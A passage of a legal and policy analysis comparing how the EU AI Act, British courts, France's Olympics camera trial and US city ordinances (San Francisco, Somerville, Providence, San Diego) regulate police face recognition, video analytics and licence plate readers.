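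Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, criticises another part of the decree, which lets police store the faces of everyone at stadiums, concerts and political demonstrations for seven days and search them if someone commits an offence. Padella argues that this evades the AI Act's ban on scraping faces from surveillance footage, because the police collect the faces first and run the recognition later. But filming a crowd is not obviously "scraping", and a search after an offence has the link to a crime that the act requires. The Law Enforcement Directive is a better basis for the objection. If the police compute templates of a whole crowd before anyone has committed an offence, it is hard to see how each template is strictly necessary.

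In September, Italy's decree was still awaiting publication in the official gazette. By 1 October, the country had switched on live face recognition, according to *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026).

### Britain without an AI Act

No statute specifically covers live face recognition by British police. They use it under their general powers, within limits set by human-rights, equality and data-protection law. The courts have had to decide whether this legal basis is sufficient.

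Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police over its use of face recognition on a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. According to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, the court found too few limits on where the police could use the system and whom they could put on a watchlist. It also faulted the force's impact assessment and its failure to check properly whether the software was biased. But the court did not consider this use disproportionate, so forces could continue once they had written better rules.

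London's Metropolitan Police adopted new rules on face recognition in September 2024, and two people challenged them. One was Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The other was Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker. In February 2024, he was passing cameras near London Bridge when the software matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

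In April 2026, the High Court rejected Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo's challenge to a police policy on live face recognition (*The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*, 2026). The policy permits live recognition in crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also specifies who may go on a watchlist and which senior officers must approve a deployment. The court found that these rules supplied what had been missing in *Bridges*.

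*The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) describes how the force finds hotspots. The force lays a grid of hexagons over London, scores each by three years of crime data, and selects those in the top quarter for the local command area. Because each hexagon is compared only with others in its command area, even a quiet part of London will have hexagons that qualify. The claimants argued that the policy left too much of the city open to scanning, but the court refused to admit expert reports on the policy's geographical reach because the issue in the case was whether the rules were clear.

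Page stresses that the ruling left much undecided. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the police's equality duty, and the court declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon, south London. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch was raising money for the appeal in *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026).

The British government now wants a statute on face recognition. It consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its plans on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent testing for bias, a binding code for the police and a separate one for businesses. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The police would use face recognition only when officers believe that wanted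 people "could be present in an area".

That is a low bar, because someone who is wanted could nearly always be present in a busy shopping street. The AI Act requires the police to target particular people for listed purposes and get outside permission. The Met's policy allows senior officers to approve deployments in hotspots, and the published British plans do not mention a judge. Important details are also still missing. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked what the tests of necessity and proportionality would look like and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. As of 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament.

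### Do the exceptions swallow the ban?

Critics of the AI Act argue that its exceptions defeat its purpose. A force that wants to find an abducted child within an hour needs cameras, software and trained staff beforehand, so a state that uses the exception has to build the network that opponents wanted to prevent. Once the network exists, adding offences to the list is easy. A live search also scans everyone who walks past the cameras, even when police are looking for only one person.

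The Law Enforcement Directive already required strict necessity and a basis in law, so defenders overstate somewhat when they reply that the act sets conditions where none existed. But under such a general test, the police decide first and a court may correct them years later. Glukhin waited almost four years for his judgment, and Thompson more than two for his. Under the act, prior authorisation lets someone outside the police refuse before the cameras are switched on, and the police cannot run live searches without a national law that allows them.

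The defenders have the better case on live searches. A London-style deployment, in which police scan high-crime areas for a long list of wanted people, could not meet the AI Act's conditions, even in a country that used every exception. The critics are more persuasive about retrospective searches, for which the conditions are much looser and do not yet apply. Police who find the rules for live searches too demanding can often record the street and search the faces later.

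## Camera analysis that does not recognise faces

If the bicycle shop's two burglars had worn masks, detectives could still have searched the recordings for a red jacket, a limp or a van's number plate. The American bans on face recognition rarely affect such searches. In Europe, nearly all of them fall under the GDPR, or under the Law Enforcement Directive when the police are searching, but the stricter biometric rules apply to only a few.

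### What the software computes and keeps

A counting program draws a box around each figure in the picture, follows the box from frame to frame and adds one to the count when it crosses a line. The operator might keep only an hourly total. The GDPR applies to the filming and the analysis, because the camera first captures recognisable people, but it does not apply to a total such as 2,000 passers-by a day. Article 9's rules on biometric data do not apply to this kind of counting, but they do apply if the operator wants to count each person only once and the software uses a template of the face or body to recognise people who come back. A program that also estimates ages from faces does not identify anyone, but it could fall under Somerville's ban, which extends to gathering information about a person from the face.

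Event detection looks for situations such as a fall or an abandoned bag. To detect a fall, the software may estimate where a person's head, hips and knees are, and raise an alert if the body drops quickly and stays down. To detect an abandoned bag, it looks for a new object that has stayed in place for a set time with nobody near it. The system stores the alert and usually a short clip. The GDPR covers this processing, but the positions of someone's joints are not biometric data as long as nobody uses them to identify the person.

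Clothing-search software labels each figure in a recording, for example as "red jacket, rucksack", and stores the labels with the time and the camera. An investigator types in a description and gets the matching clips. These labels are personal data but not biometric data, because a jacket is not a bodily trait. Gait recognition measures how a person moves, including the length and rhythm of their stride, and compares the measurements with stored ones. The GDPR's definition of biometric data includes behavioural traits, so recognising someone by gait falls under Article 9. The AI Act's ban on live identification by police is not limited to faces, but a city ordinance that mentions only faces does not cover gait.

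One product may offer several of these functions. BriefCam, a program that French police have used to search recordings by clothing and other features, also has a face recognition function. In December 2024 the CNIL reported that officers had used that function once without a legal basis, in an investigation into the 2023 riots, and ordered the interior ministry to remove or block it.

To track one person across several cameras, software computes a string of numbers from the person's whole figure and looks for a similar string in the next camera's footage. It can then store the person's route with times. The route is personal data because it singles someone out. The numbers reflect clothing and bags as well as height, build and posture, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. An operator could argue that the numbers do not uniquely identify anyone, since the software loses people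 who change their jackets. That argument may hold for a shop that deletes the numbers at closing time, but it is less convincing for a railway station that keeps them to recognise commuters the next day.

A number-plate reader finds the plate in the picture, reads the characters and stores them with a photograph, the place and the time. The plate is personal data because the authorities can look up the car's keeper, but it is not biometric data, since it describes a car. Scanning plates can still raise the same objection as scanning a crowd's faces, which is that it affects everyone scanned. In 2018 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a police plate check interferes with the rights of every driver it scans, even if the system finds no match and deletes the plate at once. This reversed the court's 2008 view that such a check does not interfere with the rights of drivers without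 a match.

| Analysis | What the operator may keep | General data-protection rules | Biometric rules | Ban on face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Totals | Apply to the filming and analysis, but not to bare totals | Do not apply | Does not apply |
| Event detection | Alerts and clips | Apply | Do not apply | Does not apply |
| Search by clothing | Labels for each figure | Apply | Do not apply | Does not apply |
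| Gait recognition | Numbers describing a person's walk | Apply | Apply | Does not apply |
| Tracking across cameras | Routes with times | Apply | Probably apply if bodily traits help to recognise people | Applies only if the software uses faces |
| Number-plate reading | Plates, photographs, places and times | Apply | Do not apply | Does not apply |

### The French experiment

France has tested event detection under a special law. The CNIL had prepared for this in July 2022 by publishing a position on "augmented" cameras, its term for cameras with software that automatically analyses people or objects. The CNIL did not accept that the software merely improves existing cameras. Guards can watch only a few screens at a time, whereas software can analyse everyone in every picture.

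The CNIL saw little difficulty with producing statistics if the software turns the pictures into anonymous totals almost immediately. For most other uses, the obstacle was the right to object, because people cannot opt out of the analysis while crossing a station. Suppliers had suggested that people could object by shaking their heads at the camera, but the CNIL did not consider this workable. It concluded that these uses need a law or regulation that sets aside the right to object. Police needed an act of parliament to detect offences automatically, and France had no such act.

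Parliament passed one in April 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics. Article 10 of the Olympics law allowed software to analyse pictures from security cameras and drones at sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, including the surrounding streets and public transport. The software could look only for events on a list that the government set by decree that August:

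1. abandoned objects;
2. weapons;
3. people or vehicles going the wrong way;
4. people or vehicles in a forbidden or sensitive area;
5. a person on the ground after a fall;
6. crowd movements;
7. too many people in one place;
8. fires.

The law excluded face recognition, any other biometric identification and any processing of biometric data. It also prohibited linking the system to other databases. The software could only alert an operator to a scene, and no decision about a person could be based on the alert alone. The prefect, the state's representative in the area, had to authorise each use for a renewable period of at most a month.

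An independent committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, evaluated the trial and reported in January 2025. It found that performance varied widely with the operator, the place and the position of the cameras. The software was best at detecting people in forbidden areas and movement in the wrong direction. Results for crowd density were mixed because the software had trouble counting people who stood close together. It did poorly at detecting abandoned objects. In one set of 270 alerts, 62% were false, only 21 were useful, and about 80 were neither false nor useful. The committee found little evidence that the software could reliably detect weapons, fires, falls or crowd movements.

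This pattern makes sense because software can detect someone stepping onto a railway track just by checking whether a figure has crossed a line, whereas to recognise an abandoned bag it has to work out whether the bag belongs to someone nearby. The software did worst on some of the dangers used to justify the law. Crowd density is also hardest to measure in packed crowds, where measuring it matters most.

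The experiment ended on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but in April the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. Parliament later revived the experiment until the end of 2027 in the law for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. If poor results lead only to more time, the experiment is unlikely to end with the technology being rejected, and opponents had predicted from the start that the Paris Olympics would bring in a lasting system. Supporters can reply that mixed results call for a longer test. The law at least still bans face recognition, and the public can see from the list what the software may look for.

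### How a shared plate network works

American cities have argued more about automated license plate readers (ALPRs) than about event detection, and most of all about those from Flock Safety, which supplies the cameras, stores the data and runs the search software. A Flock camera photographs each passing vehicle, reads its plate and sends the record to Flock's servers, where an officer can enter a plate and see where and when cameras recorded it. Ahlquist (2026), in *Providence residents debate ALPRs at Council meeting*, reports that one resident at a public hearing in Providence, Rhode Island, pointed out that the cameras can also identify vehicles by other features.

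A police force can also open its data to other forces and search theirs in return, so a small town with ten cameras can follow a car across a region. A feature called Nationwide Lookup lets an officer search participating networks across the country at once. Police value this sharing highly. "Crime does not stop at municipal boundaries," the Rhode Island police chiefs' association said in a statement quoted by News Radio 920's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026).

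The same feature makes it hard for a city to know who is searching its data. Out-of-state and federal agencies searched San Francisco's plate data more than 1.6 million times between August 2024 and February 2025, according to a lawsuit cited in *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation* (Maxwell, 2026). That figure overstates outside interest in San Francisco, because a single nationwide search counts as a search of every network it reaches. But the city's police did not know that Flock had switched on Nationwide Lookup. Outsiders can also ask someone with access to run a search on their behalf. A police audit in June 2026 found searches of San Francisco's network on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies (Bradley, 2026, *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*).

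Many residents' main fear is that immigration authorities will use the data. At the Providence hearing, the council president, Rachel Miller, read from the findings of Ron Wyden, a US senator who has investigated Flock. Flock told his office that in 2025 it had given several federal agencies access through pilot programmes that have since ended. Customs and Border Protection made only about 200 searches, and Homeland Security Investigations about 175. But Flock had told local customers that it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security, and cities had relied on that assurance when they decided whether to take part. Flock attributed the statement to internal miscommunication.

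Search logs are meant to expose abuse, but they depend on officers recording honestly and precisely why they searched. The ACLU examined 11.4 million Flock searches from a six-month period and found that in more than 14% the only reason given was "investigation", Maxwell reports. In August 2026 Flock cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven and announced a tool that flags unusual searches. The ACLU welcomed shorter storage in principle but objected that nobody had independently tested the tool, and that a new function for preserving evidence might let investigators keep data beyond seven days.

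### San Francisco keeps its readers

In 2024 San Francisco announced a network of 400 licence plate readers at about 100 intersections to fight organised shop theft and car theft (City of San Francisco, *San Francisco Begins Installing Automated License Plate Readers to Disrupt Organized Theft*). By October 2026 the city had nearly 500. Its ban on face recognition does not cover plate readers, which fall under the part of the 2019 ordinance that requires approval for other surveillance tools.

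The city's Human Rights Commission investigated after reports about the outside searches. It found that the police had not broken the sanctuary laws, which restrict the city's cooperation with federal immigration enforcement, but recommended five changes, including deleting data after 30 days (Daly and Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *City report on Flock cameras finds no sanctuary violation by SFPD*). On 29 September Mayor Daniel Lurie announced that the city would keep the cameras under tighter rules. "This technology keeps San Franciscans safe," he said, according to KQED's *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions*.

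Officers must now tie every search to an incident number and state a reason. The department reviews the logs monthly, and the Department of Police Accountability audits them once a year. Maxwell explains that the police keep plate data for 12 months. The 30-day limit in the headline of Solinsky Duryea's *SFPD will now have to delete Flock data after 30 days* (2026) applies only to data on Flock's platform. Officers need approval from police leadership and a link to an active criminal investigation to view data older than 30 days.

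San Francisco's police therefore keep plate photographs for longer than other Bay Area cities do, as Solinsky Duryea (2026) later reported in *Mayor's 'strong' policies leave police with Flock photos longer*. The department says a 2023 ordinance prevents it from shortening that period, but the supervisors who passed the ordinance can change it. The police have also switched off Nationwide Lookup, though the new policy does not give them the direct control over the feature that the commission had wanted.

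Critics doubt that the rules will help. Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid (2026), in *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards*, a post for the digital-rights group EFF, write that the policy "will do nothing to stop actual harms", such as officers stopping innocent drivers by mistake. That goes too far, since a search without an incident number is now easier to spot. It is harder to answer the objection in Sturm's *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's 'Performative'* (2026) that similar rules already existed and did not prevent questionable searches. The city's contract with Flock comes up for renewal in February 2027, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*.

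### San Diego ends its programme

About a decade ago, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlight cameras meant to supply traffic and other city data, but gave them up after public opposition (PANA, *The Flock fight was not a one-off*, 2026). It later approved a new system of streetlight cameras and, from 2023, Flock's license plate readers. A local law, the Trust Ordinance, requires the council to review the city's surveillance tools every year. In December 2025, the council reviewed 54 police technologies and voted 5–3 to keep the plate readers (Figueroa, *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network*, 2025).

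Less than a year later the council reversed that decision. Support was already weakening when it emerged that the police department's internal affairs unit had used the readers to track one of its own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that three members who had voted for the readers in 2025 changed their minds. On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to end the Flock programme and 5–2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras. Mayor Todd Gloria had already promised not to use his veto. The council kept dozens of other police technologies.

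The police department said that internal affairs had used the readers in six investigations of specific misconduct allegations, and that its rules allowed this. If so, a log or an audit would have shown no violation. Councillor Raul Campillo still called the tracking inappropriate surveillance and said that it put the whole programme in question. A narrower list of permitted purposes might have prevented the tracking, but the council no longer trusted the department enough to try one.

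### Providence votes for a ban

Providence went further by passing an ordinance that would prohibit the technology, whoever supplies it. Councillors introduced it in October, first passed it on 19 November and gave it final approval on 3 December by 9 votes to 3. It covers any camera, sensor, software or database that automatically captures, searches or shares licence plates or "other vehicle-location data" for policing, so it would also cover a new product that recognised cars by their dents. The ordinance exempts toll collection, access to car parks and traffic enforcement authorised by state law.

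The ban is not yet law. Mayor Brett Smiley promised to veto it but had not done so by 5 December, according to The Providence Focal's *Providence Residents Divided on Flock Camera Ban as Mayor Smiley Prepares Veto* (2026). The council needs ten votes to override him, one more than it had on 3 December. In November, the council in New Bedford, Massachusetts, overrode a similar veto by 8 to 3 (The Providence Focal, *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras*, 2026). That vote affected the police less, because the cameras there had been off since August.

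The Providence Focal's *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras* (2026) reports that the mayor credits the plate readers with helping police find a suspect within hours of a stabbing, and with helping in cases of missing children and fatal hit-and-runs. These cases are good reasons to want the tool, though they cannot show how many crimes the police would have solved without it. Police witnesses at the hearing suggested changing supplier if Flock was the problem, but the sponsors saw Flock as only part of it. Councillor Sue AnderBois said that organisations without the required sharing agreements had been among those using the city's data (Providence City Council, 2026), but she also objected to constant monitoring as such. A report by Rhode Island College students found that the city's 68 cameras cluster in Black, Latino and immigrant neighbourhoods.

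Even if the ban survives, drivers in Providence will still pass plate readers, because the ordinance does not apply to the State Police, who run an estimated 100 of them in the city.

### Banning a technique or an effect

San Francisco's police may not search for a face, but they may look up where a car has been. Someone who supported the 2019 ban for fear that the government would follow people to a clinic or a protest has little reason to care which method it uses. This is an argument for a law that covers tracking people by any technology. Such a law would also apply to new methods, while a ban on face recognition encourages suppliers to sell searches by clothing, gait or vehicle instead.

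American courts have applied a test of this kind. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records, because these reveal so much about the person's life. In 2021 a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to Baltimore, where police had photographed the city from aircraft. People showed up only as dots, so a ban on face recognition would not have applied to the programme. The court still found it unconstitutional, because police could follow the dots from place to place and work out who they were.

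Defenders of rules that name a technique answer that people can tell in advance whether such a rule applies. A department knows whether its software compares faces, and a journalist can find out by reading the contract. Whether several plate sightings amount to "following" someone is a matter of degree, which a court may settle only years later. A broad ban on tracking could also stop useful and fairly harmless work, such as a search for a lost child's yellow coat. And face recognition is harder to avoid than plate reading, because people can leave a car at home and governments already hold photographs of most adults.

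The argument for clarity is strong for an outright ban, because a vague definition would leave every department unsure what is banned. It is weaker for rules that permit a tool under conditions, since applying those rules requires judgement anyway. European law combines the two approaches. The GDPR covers any use of personal data, whatever the technique, and adds stricter rules for biometric data. The rules for France's experiment list both the events that software may detect and the techniques it may not use. Providence's definition comes closest to describing an effect clearly, because it bans the collection of vehicle locations for policing by any automatic means.

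San Francisco's approval rule for other surveillance tools also applies beyond face recognition, because it lets the supervisors consider how a tool affects people, whatever technique it uses. The supervisors allowed plate-reader data to be stored for a year. San Diego's council had a similar power and also approved its plate readers, but stopped approving them after it learned whom the police had been tracking.

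## What the San Francisco and Somerville ordinances forbid

San Francisco's ordinance lets the city's supervisors approve or reject plate readers, but it bans city departments outright from using face recognition. The supervisors gave it final approval by ten votes to one on 4 June 2019 (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology*, 2019), and it took effect in July without the mayor's signature. Somerville's council voted unanimously for its own ban on 27 June (ACLU of Massachusetts, 2019). Somerville's ordinance is a few hundred words long and has almost no exceptions. San Francisco's is many times longer, and the city has amended it repeatedly.

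### San Francisco's ban

Section 19B.2(d) of San Francisco's Administrative Code forbids any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or information obtained from it (City and County of San Francisco, 2019). A department may not buy the software or accept it as a gift, keep a copy it already has, log in to another agency's system, or run a search. The ban covers information so that a department can't have someone else run the search and then ask for the name.

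The code defines face recognition technology as an "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual" by their face. Because the definition includes processes that assist, it covers software that returns a ranked list of possible matches, even if a detective makes the identification. It also covers verification, so a door that unlocks when it recognizes an employee's face would break the ban. Software that counts faces, blurs them or estimates ages is not covered because it neither identifies nor verifies anyone, but it may still need the supervisors' approval as surveillance technology.

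San Francisco's ban applies to city officials, departments, boards and commissions, but not to private businesses or to state and federal agencies that work in the city. It also exempts federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port.

### Phones and other built-in features

Taken literally, the June 2019 text banned ordinary office equipment. Many phones can check their owner's face, so a department that owned one was retaining face recognition technology even if nobody had switched the function on. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), a unanimous amendment from December of that year, corrected this. A department may now possess a product that includes face recognition on four conditions:

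1. The manufacturer supplies the function as standard, and the city needs the product's other functions for essential work.
2. The department did not acquire the product for its face recognition.
3. The function cannot be deleted.
4. The department does not use it.

Before buying a product that includes face recognition, the department must state in writing that it does not want the product for that function. The city's purchasing office must state in writing that the function comes as standard, that the city needs the rest of the product, and that no version without the function is available. If the product is itself surveillance technology, the supervisors must also approve a policy for it. Departments that possess face recognition on these terms must certify every year that they are complying, and publish the certificate.

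These conditions matter most for video analytics, because one product often combines a clothing search with a face search. If the vendor also sells a version without the face search, the department has to buy that one. If no such version exists and the face search cannot be deleted, it stays on the department's computers, and the annual certificate is almost the only evidence the public has that nobody has used it.

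The December amendment also limited both parts of the ban to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". This exempts employees who unlock their own phones by face, but it makes the ban on information ambiguous. If the added words describe where the face recognition runs, the ban doesn't cover a search that another agency runs on its own computers, and a San Francisco detective could ask for one. If they describe where the employee receives the information, opening a match on a city computer would break the rule.

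The stricter reading fits the rest of the section better. Subsection (e) excuses a department that receives face recognition results by accident, but only if it did not ask for them. This exception would have little purpose if the ban never covered results from outside. The non-profit Secure Justice takes the stricter view in a 2024 lawsuit that accuses the police of having others run their searches (48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025)).

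### Results that nobody asked for

Subsection (e) covers the "inadvertent or unintentional" receipt, retention, access to or use of face recognition results. It applies only if the department did not request or solicit the information and logs what happened in its Annual Surveillance Report.

An officer who opens an unexpected e-mail and finds a match in it has clearly done nothing wrong. It is less clear whether the officer may then arrest the man it identifies, because that would be a deliberate use of the match, which is hard to call unintentional. The police could answer that the subsection's conditions concern only whether the department asked for the information and logged it. The exception would be much narrower if the supervisors had allowed accidental receipt without mentioning use.

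The word "solicit" leaves another gap. A detective might send a still from a robbery to neighbouring police forces and ask whether anyone knows the man. If one of them runs the picture through face recognition software and sends back a name, the detective can argue that the department never solicited a face search, because the request was only for a name.

### The sheriff, the district attorney and emergencies

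The sheriff and the district attorney can exempt themselves from the whole chapter when they investigate or prosecute. To do so, they must certify in writing to the Controller, the city's chief auditor, that they need a specific surveillance technology for that work. They must also explain how the chapter would obstruct them, or declare that giving the explanation would itself obstruct them. The certificate is a public record, and a copy goes to the clerk of the Board of Supervisors. The supervisors can hold a hearing and ask questions, but the chapter gives them no power to refuse the exemption.

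Since an office that has filed these papers no longer counts as a department for that work, the face recognition ban does not apply to it either. The sheriff could therefore lawfully use software that the police chief may not. The exemption exists because San Francisco is a county as well as a city, and a California statute forbids county supervisors to obstruct a sheriff's investigations or a district attorney's investigations and prosecutions.

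The police have no comparable exemption from the ban, and probably no emergency exemption either. Section 19B.7 lets any department use surveillance technology for up to seven days "without following the provisions of this Chapter 19B" if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The code lists facial recognition software as an example of surveillance technology, so the rule could be read to allow its use in a search for a kidnapped child. But the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, except for certain listed subsections, and the emergency rule is not among them. The better reading is that the emergency rule lets police borrow other surveillance technology, such as a drone, without lifting the ban on face recognition.

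### Approval for everything else

For other tools, a department needs a Surveillance Technology Policy that the supervisors have approved by ordinance. The duty arises before the department seeks funds for a tool, acquires or borrows it, or uses it for a new purpose or in a new place. It also arises before the department agrees to share a tool with an outside body or to receive data regularly from one. The usual procedure is this:

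1. The department writes a Surveillance Impact Report, which covers how the tool works, what it costs, how it may affect civil liberties and how other governments have fared with it.
2. It drafts the policy, which must settle 12 matters, including permitted and prohibited uses, who has access, how long the data are kept, who else may receive them and what happens to staff who break the rules.
3. The Committee on Information Technology, a city body known as COIT, holds a public hearing and recommends that the supervisors adopt, change or reject the policy.
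4. The department publishes both documents at least 30 days before the supervisors first consider them in public.
5. The supervisors vote. Their stated standard is that the benefits must outweigh the costs, that the policy must protect civil liberties, and that the tool's use must neither discriminate nor have a disparate impact on any community.

The impact report resembles the assessment that Article 35 of the GDPR requires. However, a European operator usually judges its own assessment, while in San Francisco elected politicians vote in public.

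The Department of Public Works went through a shorter version of this process in 2026, described in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Amendments to Public Works Surveillance Technology Policies* (2026). It had tested 11 plate readers, nine of them at fixed spots in one district, to deter people from dumping rubbish in the street. It then wanted to add cameras that can turn and zoom to record drivers and passengers in the act, and to use the system for "public education". A change of purpose requires new approval, but the department could skip COIT because it was amending an existing policy. The supervisors approved the request 10–0 in June, along with a wider policy for the department's drones. The approval does not permit anyone to use face recognition on the passengers.

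### How the San Francisco text has changed

The approval procedure has become easier for departments since 2019. Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2024, lets the police use a new tool for up to a year before the supervisors act (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2026). *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2024) then moved the drafting of policies from COIT to the departments that want the tools. After its first annual report, a department now has to report only every two years. The amendment also removed the extendable 180-day deadline for submitting policies on tools that departments already owned in 2019. Departments may keep using these tools until the supervisors pass a policy. COIT must publish the number of tools still waiting for a policy every six months.

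In July 2026 the supervisors voted 7–4 to have the Controller audit surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. Mission Local (2026) reports that the change was part of a 362-page ordinance to clean up the city's codes. None of these amendments changed the ban on face recognition, and Proposition E's one-year grace period does not apply to face recognition because the ban overrides the rest of the chapter.

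The ban soon became harder to enforce. The June 2019 text let "any person" sue over a violation after giving the city 30 days' notice. Under the December amendment, only a person "affected" by the violation can sue, and only if the city fails to correct it within those 30 days. A department that breaks the ban can therefore avoid a court order by stopping within 30 days of being notified, though it must then post a notice describing the correction.

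A plaintiff who wins can get a court order against the city but no damages, and the city pays the plaintiff's legal costs. Three supervisors introduced a bill in September 2025 to end that payment (The Voice of San Francisco), and it was still pending in July 2026, according to the San Francisco Public Press. If it passed, plaintiffs would have to pay their own lawyers for a judgment that brings them no money, which few individuals would do.

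### Somerville's shorter and stricter text

Somerville City Council's *Banning the usage of facial technology surveillance in Somerville* opens with reasons for the ban, including that widespread face surveillance amounts to "requiring every person to carry and display a personal photo identification card". The council also considered the benefits "few and speculative". Given these views, it had little reason to write exceptions, and the text contains none for unsolicited results, built-in features or emergencies.

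Somerville's ban uses the same four verbs as San Francisco's but covers more technology. It defines "face surveillance" as any at least partly automated process that uses the face to help with "identifying an individual, capturing information about an individual". An "or" seems to be missing. If the phrase is a list, the city may not use software that guesses a visitor's age or mood, even if the software never identifies anyone. Six months later, Northampton, another Massachusetts city, adopted nearly the same definition but added the word "by". Its ban covers identifying someone "by capturing information" about them (City of Northampton (2019)), so age estimation alone would be lawful there. Somerville's wording is clumsy, but it is most naturally read as a list.

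Somerville's ordinance also binds more people than San Francisco's. It defines a "Somerville official" as any person or entity acting on the city's behalf, expressly including contractors, subcontractors and vendors. If Somerville hires a company to analyse footage from its squares, the company may not use face recognition for that job, even on its own computers and at its own expense. San Francisco's definition of a department does not mention contractors.

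Somerville also gives people stronger remedies. Anyone can go to court to stop a violation, without first giving notice. A person whose face the city has searched, or about whom it has obtained information, can claim actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 or $100 for each violation, whichever is greater. Someone whose face the police searched four times would get at least $1,000, and someone whose face they searched 25 times at least $2,500. The minimum is most threatening when a system scans a crowd. If the city ran live recognition in a square for a day and scanned 3,000 people, each could claim $1,000:

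3,000 × $1,000 = $3 million

People in the crowd would not have to prove harm, whereas claimants under the GDPR must. The ordinance allows damages claims against the city but not against its contractors. Employees who break the ban may face retraining, suspension or dismissal.

Somerville's ordinance bars evidence derived from a violation, but only in courts, grand juries and other bodies "subject to the jurisdiction of the City of Somerville". Massachusetts criminal courts are run by the state, so the rule probably helps someone at a city licensing hearing more than someone on trial for robbery. Biometric Update's *Somerville second U.S. city to ban public biometric facial recognition* likewise describes it as a bar on using the data in municipal proceedings.

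The councillors spent several hours amending the ordinance before adopting it. The copy published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) already contains the rules on evidence and damages, but it lacks a provision, mentioned by Biometric Update, for an allowance at state or federal level. This could matter in a dispute over results from a federal agency, so a lawyer would have to rely on the city's official code.

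### Massachusetts law on police searches

Somerville's police must also follow a state law, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 220*. Since July 2021, *Section 220* has required any police force that wants a face recognition search to send a written request to the registry of motor vehicles, the state police or the FBI. The force can request a search only with a court order, in an emergency involving a substantial risk of harm, or to identify a dead person. To get an order, it must show reasonable grounds to believe that the result would be relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation or would reduce a substantial risk of harm. That is easier than showing probable cause, the usual standard for a search warrant. Police must document every search, and the state publishes statistics once a year.

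Two exceptions in Somerville's ordinance resemble San Francisco's. Police may have phones and tablets that recognise their users, and they may receive evidence from a face recognition system if no public official knowingly solicited it in breach of the rules on searches.

Section 220 defines a search as comparing a picture of an unknown person with pictures of known people, and excludes video from the pictures searched. The definition therefore does not seem to cover police searching a month of station recordings for the face of a suspect whose name they already know. The AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach, since it will require authorisation for tracing a known suspect but not for the first attempt to identify an unknown one.

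The state law does not mention local bans. Under the Massachusetts constitution, a city may pass its own rules as long as they do not conflict with state law. Section 220 allows police to request face recognition searches under certain conditions but never requires them to, so a Somerville detective can obey both laws by not requesting one. A detective in a town without a ban can get a court order and send the picture to the state police.

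The state police can use face recognition to search for a suspect in a Somerville crime, because they do not act on the city's behalf. Their detectives lead most homicide investigations outside the state's largest cities. The ban therefore hinders murder investigations in Somerville less than burglary investigations, which the city's own officers conduct.

The ACLU of Massachusetts considers section 220 far too weak. The legislature passed stricter rules in 2020, but Governor Charlie Baker rejected them and later signed a compromise. A bill to replace section 220, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025), would allow only the state police to run searches for other forces. It would require a warrant based on probable cause that the person had committed a felony, except in emergencies and for identifying the dead. It would also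 ban police from running face recognition on live or recorded video and give defendants the right to know that a search had identified them. In August 2026 the legislature listed the bill as waiting in the House Committee on Ways and Means, where it had been since October 2025. If it does not pass before the legislature's term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

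### The two ordinances side by side

| | San Francisco, as amended | Somerville, 2019 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | City officials, departments, boards and commissions; the sheriff and district attorney can exempt their investigations and prosecutions | The city and anyone acting for it, including contractors and vendors |
| What is banned | Obtaining, keeping, accessing or using technology that identifies or verifies people by the face, or information from it, on city-issued products | The same acts, for technology that identifies people or captures information about them from the face |
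| Information from third parties | Allowed if the department did not ask for it and logs it | Banned, with no exception for unsolicited information |
| Other exceptions | Built-in features that nobody can delete or uses; purchases with written findings; federally regulated parts of the airport and port | None |
| Remedies | Court order, after 30 days in which the city can correct the violation; legal costs; no damages | Court order without notice; damages of at least $1,000; legal costs; exclusion of evidence from city proceedings; discipline for employees |

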